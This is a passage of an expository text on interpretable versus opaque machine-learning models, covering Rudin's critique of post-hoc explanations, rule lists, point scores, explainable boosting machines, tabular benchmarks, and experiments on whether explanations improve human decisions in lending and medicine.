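Nobody knows how to build a readable model that can do what a large language model does. But models that score loan applicants, patients or defendants usually work from a table with one row per person and one column per fact. If a readable model predicts as accurately as an opaque one from such a table, the developer doesn't need the opaque model, and most of the dispute over explaining it becomes irrelevant.

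### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, it would equal the model, and the developer could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the person who receives it can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong cases. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Many models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. A second model could reproduce many of their predictions using race, and a defendant could then be told that race was the reason, although the original model never used it.

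The first step of the argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower explanation can be exactly right. For example, "Low debt would have raised your score from 60 to 90" is true of the loan model, though it leaves out most of the formula. So by this argument, an explanation must be either incomplete or partly wrong, and how much this matters depends on what the reader needs to know.

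Rudin also has practical objections. A judge who knows that a crime was unusually serious can't tell how far to adjust an opaque score that may or may not already reflect it. Complicated models also invite clerical mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks get each of 130 entries wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, the chance of at least one mistake is

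1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

People put up with such drawbacks because they expect opaque models to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they must be, at least for data whose columns already mean something. DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme included a chart of accuracy falling as readability rose, but the axes had no units and the chart wasn't based on data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

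### Rule lists and point scores

The shortest readable models are rule lists. This one predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, using data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
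4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1 percent of the cases. Three rules with an error of 35 percent would total 0.38, which is better than the 0.40 for ten rules with an error of 30 percent. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of the possible lists, and it found the best one for these data in less than a minute.

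Older programs for building readable models add conditions one at a time and can end up with 200 when five would be enough. These programs contributed to the poor reputation of readable models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman was grading CART, his own tree-building program from 1984, which did not search for the most accurate tree.

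A point score adds up small whole numbers. Doctors have devised hundreds of them by hand, and a program called RiskSLIM now finds them from data. One of its scores predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives a point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and it deducts a point for being 40 or older. The published risks follow the formula

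risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

Someone released at age 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 percent. Someone released at 41 with the same record scores 0, which corresponds to a risk of 26.9 percent.

### Additive models

An additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the heights:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

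A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, which is often too rigid. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, a pattern that a straight line cannot represent.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is the best-known modern version. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) describes how it divides each input's range into bins and gives each bin a constant contribution. For example, a lender's EBM might give −10 points for less than a year in the current job, 0 for one to three years and +6 for anything longer, with similar tables for income and debt. An applicant can look up each contribution and add them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the explanation of a single prediction exact because the model computes the same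 sum.

Separate curves can't represent inputs that work in combination. EBMs can add terms for pairs of inputs, as the loan formula does with 20AB, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when combinations of many inputs dominate. Sometimes the loss changes nothing that matters. The best additive imitation of the loan formula, counting all eight kinds of applicant equally, is

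Score ≈ 15 + 40A + 20B + 10C

It gets every score wrong by 5 points and every decision right.

### The Rashomon set

The loan formula, its additive imitation and the rule "grant the loan if income is sufficient and debt is low" are three different models that make identical decisions. Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) turns the idea into something measurable. The Rashomon set contains every model in a family whose error on the training data is close to the lowest possible:

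error of the model ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is the difference the developer is willing to ignore. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the whole family that belongs to the set.

The size of the set matters because a large set probably includes a simple model. For example, if many curves close to a wiggly one fit the same scattered points almost as well, some of them will be smoother. A developer could then expect a good readable model to exist before finding it, which is useful because the search can take a lot of computing. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the rule of thumb that the set is probably large if several very different kinds of model perform alike.

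Randomness in the outcomes tends to enlarge the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Two borrowers with the same record may differ in whether they repay because one of them falls ill. A very flexible model would fit these accidents too, so the analyst switches to a simpler family of models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that a larger share of this simpler family comes close to the best result, and that even simpler models can often approximate the models in it. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves part of this for ridge regression, a type of linear model, by showing that adding noise to the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of models in a family that come close to the best result.

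A large set of about equally accurate models probably includes a readable one, but only if simple functions can approximate the complicated ones. Where the inputs almost determine the outcome, the set may be small. Using two models with the same error rate can lead a bank to refuse different applicants, so the bank can't defend a particular refusal by saying that it chose the most accurate model. Rudin welcomes the variety because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but applicants may object if the bank would have accepted them using an equally accurate model.

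### Recidivism and credit scoring

On the Broward County data, the three-rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error, predicting arrests that don't happen and missing those that do. The result shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula with over 130 inputs. It doesn't compare a readable model with a complex learned one, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks from its documentation that it would be readable if the company published it. Other studies Rudin cites did make that comparison and found about equal accuracy for many types of crime and definitions of reoffending. Readers of the list can also see that it treats men of 18 to 20 differently from women of the same age, a choice that a court might want to debate.

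Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001 that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs had performed the same on test data. His additive "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception.

In 2018 FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan default and then explain it. Rudin's group entered a readable additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between readable and opaque models on the competition's data.

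A later benchmark, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, one of which contains 10,459 home-equity credit records that appear to be the competition's data. Models were scored on the credit records by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The EBM scored 0.799 and the best opaque model, TabPFNv2, scored 0.801, a gap smaller than the variation of about 0.005 between test runs. A plain linear model scored 0.786.

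### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Other datasets in the same benchmark give different answers. These are the best results for each kind of model:

| Prediction | Measure | Linear | EBM | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default on credit cards | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | AUC | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
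| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |
| Physical property of a protein | Error | 5.14 | 4.23 | 2.91 |

Higher is better for AUC and lower for error. The opaque models perform much better on the wing and protein data, which fits Rudin's theory because chance plays a smaller part in physical measurements. The coupon result is harder to reconcile with the theory, since whether a driver accepts a coupon surely depends partly on chance. In the bankruptcy results, the shortfall from perfect ranking drops by almost half, from 0.036 to 0.019, although the AUC figures look close.

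TabPFNv2 is a large network for tabular data, pretrained on artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts new cases without further training. It is harder to explain than most opaque models because each prediction depends on the whole table as well as on the new case.

Such models have improved quickly. TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, in which a lead of d points means an expected share of wins of

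1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

In 2025 the EBM had 1,292 points and the leading model had 1,569. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a leaderboard from late October 2026. On it, the EBM has 1,254 points, LightGBM (a widely used model made of many decision trees) has 1,411, TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859, and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957. By the formula, the EBM should lose to LightGBM on about 71 percent of datasets and to TabPFN-3.5 on about 97 percent.

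Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a lead of 0.002 on the credit data counts as much as halving the error on the wing data. The leaderboard also reports how much the best model for each dataset would reduce a given model's error, on average. That figure is 34 percent for the linear model, 21 percent for the EBM and 17 percent for LightGBM. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports 7 percent for its own model on a September version of the leaderboard. The EBM is close to the tree-based models that were the standard for years, but well behind the newest pretrained ones. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no dent in many problems with noisy outcomes, "because they can't". That claim is now too strong as a general rule, although it still describes the credit data well.

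Two other studies from 2026 report results more favorable to readable models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six models on 40 datasets. The EBM had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, against 0.9174 for LightGBM. But 16 of the datasets were artificial, and the comparison included no pretrained model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did include pretrained models. In its main comparison on survey data, the EBM had an AUC of 0.8430 and the pretrained model TabICL had 0.8440, a difference well within the margin of 0.005 that the researchers had set in advance. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

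Choosing between readable models is also difficult. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which would do best. A developer who finds one readable model inaccurate therefore can't conclude that the others would be too.

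### Images, language and weather

Opaque models are far more accurate than readable ones when individual inputs have no meaning of their own. A single pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph shows a cat, and moving the cat slightly changes thousands of pixels, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. The same is true of single letters in a text. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate with both images and text, and attributes this to the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

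Some image networks are partly readable. Rudin describes one that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and bases its answer on a weighted sum of the similarities. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. The reader can see which parts the network matched, but the similarity scores still come from an opaque network.

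In weather forecasting, opaque models compete with simulations based on physics. Google DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2023 that its GraphCast network beat the leading European simulation on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. Nobody could work through such a simulation by hand either, but scientists know what each equation represents, so Gambhir and colleagues would call it explainable. Forecasters learn within days whether a prediction was right, which makes validation much easier than in lending.

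### How large a readable model can be

Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can hold seven items in mind at once, give or take two, and elsewhere describes simple models as ones that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. The arrest list meets both standards. An EBM for the home-equity data has one curve for each of its 23 inputs, plus any terms for pairs of inputs. One of TabArena's datasets has 1,777 columns, and nobody could take in an EBM with that many curves, although each curve would be easy to read. TabArena also averages at least eight separately trained EBMs for each result, which makes its version harder to read than a single EBM.

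The readable models that do best in benchmarks are also among the largest, which weakens the case against a trade-off between accuracy and readability. In the study of 40 datasets, two models designed to be more compact scored 0.9105 and 0.9048, about 0.008 and 0.014 below the explainable boosting machine (EBM). The loss in accuracy from using a small model varies widely. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) tests models that predict high-ozone days, using a dataset with 72 measurements. A model that used one measurement reached an AUC of 0.802, and a model that used five, with no interactions between them, reached 0.878.

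The reasons for a large model's decisions can still be short and exact. Rudin's example is a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The list could have hundreds of entries, but showing a refused applicant one that applies is enough to justify the refusal under the lender's rules. The applicant may need to know more to get approved, because someone who fixes one problem may still meet another condition.

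### Correlated inputs

A reader can follow every step of a model and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a lender records income and spending on the same scale, and the two are nearly equal for every applicant. These three formulas then give nearly the same scores:

- 10 × income
- 5 × income + 5 × spending
- 30 × income − 20 × spending

The first suggests that spending less would make no difference, the second that it would hurt, and the third that it would help. The data can't show which is right because they include hardly anyone with a high income and low spending. An EBM has the same problem, since it can divide one effect between two similar inputs in many ways.

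Even when a weight or curve is stable, the pattern it describes in the data may not be causal, as with the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. A lender can also still choose, among equally accurate readable models, the one whose reasons look best.

### What a developer should have to show

Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. Companies have little reason to look for a readable model on their own, since they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not for a rule list that anyone can copy. The proposal requires someone to decide what counts as equal, and on the benchmarks that decision depends heavily on the measure. A regulator could easily call scores of 0.799 and 0.801 equal, but whether 0.964 and 0.981 count as equal depends on how much harm the extra mistakes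 would do.

Rudin's weaker proposal avoids this difficulty by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly advises developers to start with a simple model, make it more complex in steps, and measure the gain from each step. A hospital or a bank could then see how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model and decide whether to accept the loss.

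## Experiments on people who decide with the help of explanations

Benchmarks of readable and opaque models measure how often a model is right on its own. But in a bank or hospital, the decision is usually made by a person who sees the model's output and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Researchers have run dozens of experiments to test whether people decide better with the output and an explanation than with the output alone. On average, the explanation improves their decisions very little.

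### Why an experiment needs three groups

A well-designed experiment randomly assigns people to three groups, or arms. The first decides unaided, the second sees the model's output, and the third sees the output with an explanation. Comparing the first two groups shows how much the output helps, and comparing the last two shows how much the explanation adds.

If a study has no condition in which people see only the model's output, readers can mistake the output's benefit for the explanation's. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this mistake can be. The same clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, first unaided, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on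 melanomas and on moles, was 66.2 percent, 72.3 percent and 73.2 percent respectively. Someone who compared only the first and last conditions would credit the explained model with a gain of 7 points. But the clinicians had gained 6.1 of those points before they saw any explanation, and the other 0.9 could easily be chance.

### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. The comparison with unaided people covers 4,589 participants, and the comparison with people who saw only the output covers 7,706. Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference:

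effect = (average score with explanation − average score without) / standard deviation

People who had a model's output and an explanation did better than unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They did better than people who had only the output by 0.09 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the participants' scores vary. If it were 10 percentage points, the gains would be 5.2 and 0.9 points.

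Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were too little information about how researchers assigned people to groups, participants dropped after assignment, and no analysis plan published in advance. In the comparison with output alone, the effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with unaided people showed no such pattern, so the benefit of the output itself looks reliable.

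The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but chance could easily produce gaps this small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Several of these studies linked similar past cases and explanations that name recognisable medical signs to both better decisions and better opinions of the model. Attributions such as heat maps more often improved only the opinions. But the reviewers did not pool the effects, and they call the evidence "methodologically fragile". Haag's analysis has no separate category for explanations that name medical signs, so the two reviews don't contradict each other on that point.

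An average near zero could come from large benefits in some studies and large harms in others. Haag found some variation of this kind, but most of it came from five unusual results. Without them, the effect was 0.10 and the remaining studies were fairly consistent. So in most of the situations researchers have tested, explanations probably help a little or not at all.

### Right advice and wrong advice

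How well a person does with a model depends on how they treat its right and wrong outputs. If the model is right in a share p of cases, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where a is the share of right outputs the person accepts and r is the share of wrong outputs the person replaces with the right answer. Overreliance keeps r low. An ideal explanation would raise both a and r.

An explanation may instead make people accept more outputs of every kind. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who accepts a wrong output gets the answer wrong. If acceptance of right and wrong outputs rises by the same amount d, accuracy changes by

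p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

If a model is right 70 percent of the time, a person who accepts its answers 5 percentage points more often becomes 2 points more accurate. This happens because the model is usually right, even though the person is no better at telling when it is wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern. Their 320 online participants judged either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also read an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles noticeably changed the participants' accuracy. People who read the neutral explanation followed the predictions more often than people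 who read none, and in the explanation groups reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. The exaggerated language of the extremely persuasive style made people slower to decide but did not increase reliance further. A lender therefore can't prevent overreliance just by keeping its explanations neutral.

### Warning people about a biased model

Explanations should be most valuable when a model has a systematic fault that its users cannot see in the output. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.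 The researchers randomly chose half of them to see a heat map with each model's output. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Their accuracy then changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Output alone | Output with heat map |
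|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as signs of low bone density, which is common in old age. Clinicians who saw the heat maps still lost almost as much accuracy as those who did not, and the difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps may help somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not offset the accuracy lost because of the biased models.

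Jabbour thinks the difficulty is that clinicians have to interpret such an explanation. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model may be estimating the patient's age, and then that it may be using age as a shortcut to pneumonia. Developers who already suspect a fault can use a heat map to confirm it, as earlier tests on X-ray models showed, but a busy clinician has no specific fault in mind to check for.

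### People who can see the whole formula

A readable model seems to solve this problem, because the user sees the actual calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested that idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw it as a black box. The model used either two facts about each apartment or all eight shown on the screen. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction, so only the presentation could cause a difference in behaviour.

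People who saw the two-fact formula best predicted the model's output, so they did understand it better. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although the model's estimates were more accurate than theirs. Two unusual apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula corrected these prices less than people who saw a black box. The result was the same when the researchers scaled New York's prices down to typical American ones.

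The researchers suspected that the weights and numbers distracted people from the odd apartment in front of them. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model. The researchers measured how far they then moved toward the model's price:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's price − first estimate)

Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a price of $1.4 million has a weight of 0.5. The weights were about the same for the simple visible formula and the complicated black box. But people who saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared for participants who saw a note that an apartment was unusual. Both remedies take little effort and don't require explaining the model.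 A bank could ask loan officers to record their own view of an application before they see the score, and could flag applications unlike those in the training data.

Seeing a model's formula can also lead people to reject good advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decide how many products to send to each store. The company had a readable model and an opaque one that performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and made better decisions with it.

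Interviews with 14 employees suggested two reasons. First, employees rejected the readable model's advice because they thought they understood its workings better than they did, which DeStefano and colleagues call "overconfident troubleshooting". This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth that Rozenblit and Keil found in people's understanding of zippers and toilets. MIT Sloan, the business school that published the study, notes that the opaque model was harder to question. Second, employees were more willing to accept the opaque model because colleagues they respected had helped develop and test it.

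This evidence is unusually realistic because the employees were making real decisions in their own jobs. But it comes from one company, where accepting more recommendations helped because the recommendations were good. The clinicians with the biased models would have done worse with the same willingness to accept an opaque model. People corrected a readable model too little in the apartment study and overruled one too often at the fashion company, so seeing how a model works did not reliably help them recognise its mistakes.

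### Doctors who did better with explanations

Some experiments have found that explanations make specialists more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) followed up the 2024 skin cancer study by having 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 photographs each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9 percent with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7 percent when explanations were added, a significant gain of 2.8 points. In both studies the explanations named signs that dermatologists already look for, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and outlined them on the photograph.

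The researchers suggest several reasons why they found a gain in 2025 but not in 2024. The later model was more accurate. In 2025 the dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, whereas in 2024 they also had to rate their confidence and trust. The later explanations showed only the sign the model was most confident about, while the earlier ones listed every sign it had detected, including doubtful ones. If that last reason is right, a shorter explanation can be more useful than a complete one.

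Part of the gain may have come from practice rather than the explanations, because every dermatologist saw the same photographs twice, first with the plain diagnosis and then with explanations. The researchers reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But practice with the task could help even someone who remembered none of the pictures, and the study had no group that went through both rounds without explanations.

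In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in an experiment with separate groups. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked without a model, and the others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. Radiologists who read the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked without a model, 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list.

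Reading the explanation does not account for all of the 7.2 points, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its answers. It was right in 80 percent of cases with reasoning and 75 percent without. Radiologists who read the reasoning accepted a little over 90 percent of correct diagnoses, so the additional correct answers could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference, and the results still favoured the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness. The experiment therefore provides a good reason to ask a language model to reason before it advises a doctor, but only weak evidence that reading the reasoning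 improves the doctor's judgement.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists accepted about 30 percent of wrong diagnoses when they read the reasoning and between 25 and 31 percent when they saw only the diagnosis. With the list, they accepted between 63 and 80 percent of wrong first choices, perhaps because seeing five options discouraged them from thinking of a sixth. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, even the group that saw its output in the best format.

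### Trust is not accuracy

Developers often judge an explanation by asking users whether they trust the model more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4 percent (0.2 squared) of the differences in trust. This link is weak, and a stronger one would not necessarily be better, because people can trust a model more without making better decisions.

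In the 2024 skin cancer study, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the model by 17.5 percent and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 percent, with no significant gain in accuracy. A hospital that relied on a survey of its doctors would have concluded that the explanations worked. The clinicians also agreed with the model more often when it gave explanations. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63 percent without explanations to 67.9 percent with them, although this increase was not significant. Clinicians trusted the model just as much when its confidence was low as when it was high, even though the version with explanations showed whether its confidence was high or low.

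Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two effects by showing people a model's answer before its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants chose an answer, then could change it after seeing the model's answer and again after seeing the explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent after they saw the model's answer, while their average confidence hardly changed. After they saw the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but accuracy did not improve (48.8 percent).

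### When explanations reduce overreliance

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 people into four groups and chose questions so that the model was right on 6 out of 10. The results, in percent, were:

| What people saw with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
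|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Probability of each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. People accepted 89.2 percent of the model's right answers and corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong ones. Since the model was right 60 percent of the time, their overall accuracy was 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5 percent, as in the table. This was better than the 60 percent they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. But people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers, and the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

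The contrast with the visual puzzles suggests that an explanation helps when a person can check it. People can compare each step of a logical argument with the text of the question. To check a written claim about a visual pattern, they have to study the panels again, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. In a separate experiment with 100 people, Cohen and colleagues found that adding a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities to the model's answer did not significantly improve accuracy on the puzzles. But ease of checking can't be the whole reason for the LSAT result, since people could also check the experts' explanations and gained much less from them.

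Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give a more general account. They argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an output against what they would gain from it. A simple version of this reasoning is that a person checks if

chance of an error × value of catching it > cost of checking

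Suppose a loan model is wrong about one application in ten and the bank pays loan officers $20 for each error they catch. A check is worth $2 on average. If going through the whole file takes effort that an officer values at $5, the officer will accept the model's score without checking. If an explanation points to the one record that decided the case and reduces the effort to $1, checking is worthwhile. Raising the reward to $60 would also make checking worthwhile, even without the explanation, because a check would be worth $6.

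Experiments by Vasconcelos et al. support this account. When the task was harder, so that checking without an explanation took more effort, people used the explanations and overrelied less than people who saw only the prediction. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people were offered a bonus for good work. People were also willing to give up some of their payment to get a model with more understandable explanations. Many explanations don't make an output easier to check, which may help explain why the average effect across experiments is so small. A loan officer can't compare a Shapley value of −12.5 for debt with anything in the file, but an officer who is told that the model refused the loan because the file shows high debt can check whether that record is right.

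### What vignettes and crowd workers cannot show

Many participants in these experiments are crowd workers, who do short tasks online for a small payment. Those in the first apartment experiment received $2.50 each, however well they did. Crowd workers have less knowledge than professionals to check an explanation against, and less reason to make the effort, so their results may underestimate how much explanations can help experts. But the clinicians in the 2024 skin cancer study and in Jabbour's experiment knew their subjects well and also gained little, so lack of expertise can't be the only reason for the weak results.

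Vignettes leave out much of a doctor's normal work, such as examining the patient, ordering another test or asking a colleague. They also contain a much higher share of difficult cases and model errors than ordinary work. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the model was wrong 40 percent of the time, and half of the model outputs in Jabbour's experiment came from biased models. Someone who uses a model that is wrong once in a hundred cases may stop checking it after a few weeks. People may also slowly learn from explanations where a model tends to fail. An experiment that lasts for 20 cases can't detect either change.

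The value of a gain in accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Half of the lesions in the 2025 skin cancer study were melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are benign. Suppose explanations raised the share of melanomas that doctors recognise by 10 percentage points and lowered the share of benign lesions they recognise by 4. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares, would rise by 3 points. In a clinic where 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas and the rest are benign, doctors would find 2 more cancers and raise about 39 more false alarms. That may well be a good exchange, but a single accuracy figure from a balanced set of photographs isn't enough to judge it.

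These experiments also measure only how well the person using the model decides. They do not test whether an explanation helps a rejected applicant find a mistake in their file, or helps a developer find a fault in the model before release. A vignette ends with the diagnosis, so finding out whether patients do better requires a trial in actual care.

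## What happened when opaque models were put into service

Researchers have tested a few opaque models in patient care, where they can see what happens after the decision. Weather services have scored others against thousands of real outcomes. These records include the best evidence for the view that proof of reliability is enough to justify deployment. They also include cases where developers had such proof, but for the wrong outcome or the wrong patients.

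### A randomised trial of breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an opaque commercial program could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the standard double reading or to reading with the program's support. The program scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

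*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, collects the results the trial published in stages. Reading with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. To check that the program wasn't causing radiologists to miss other cancers, the researchers also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it.

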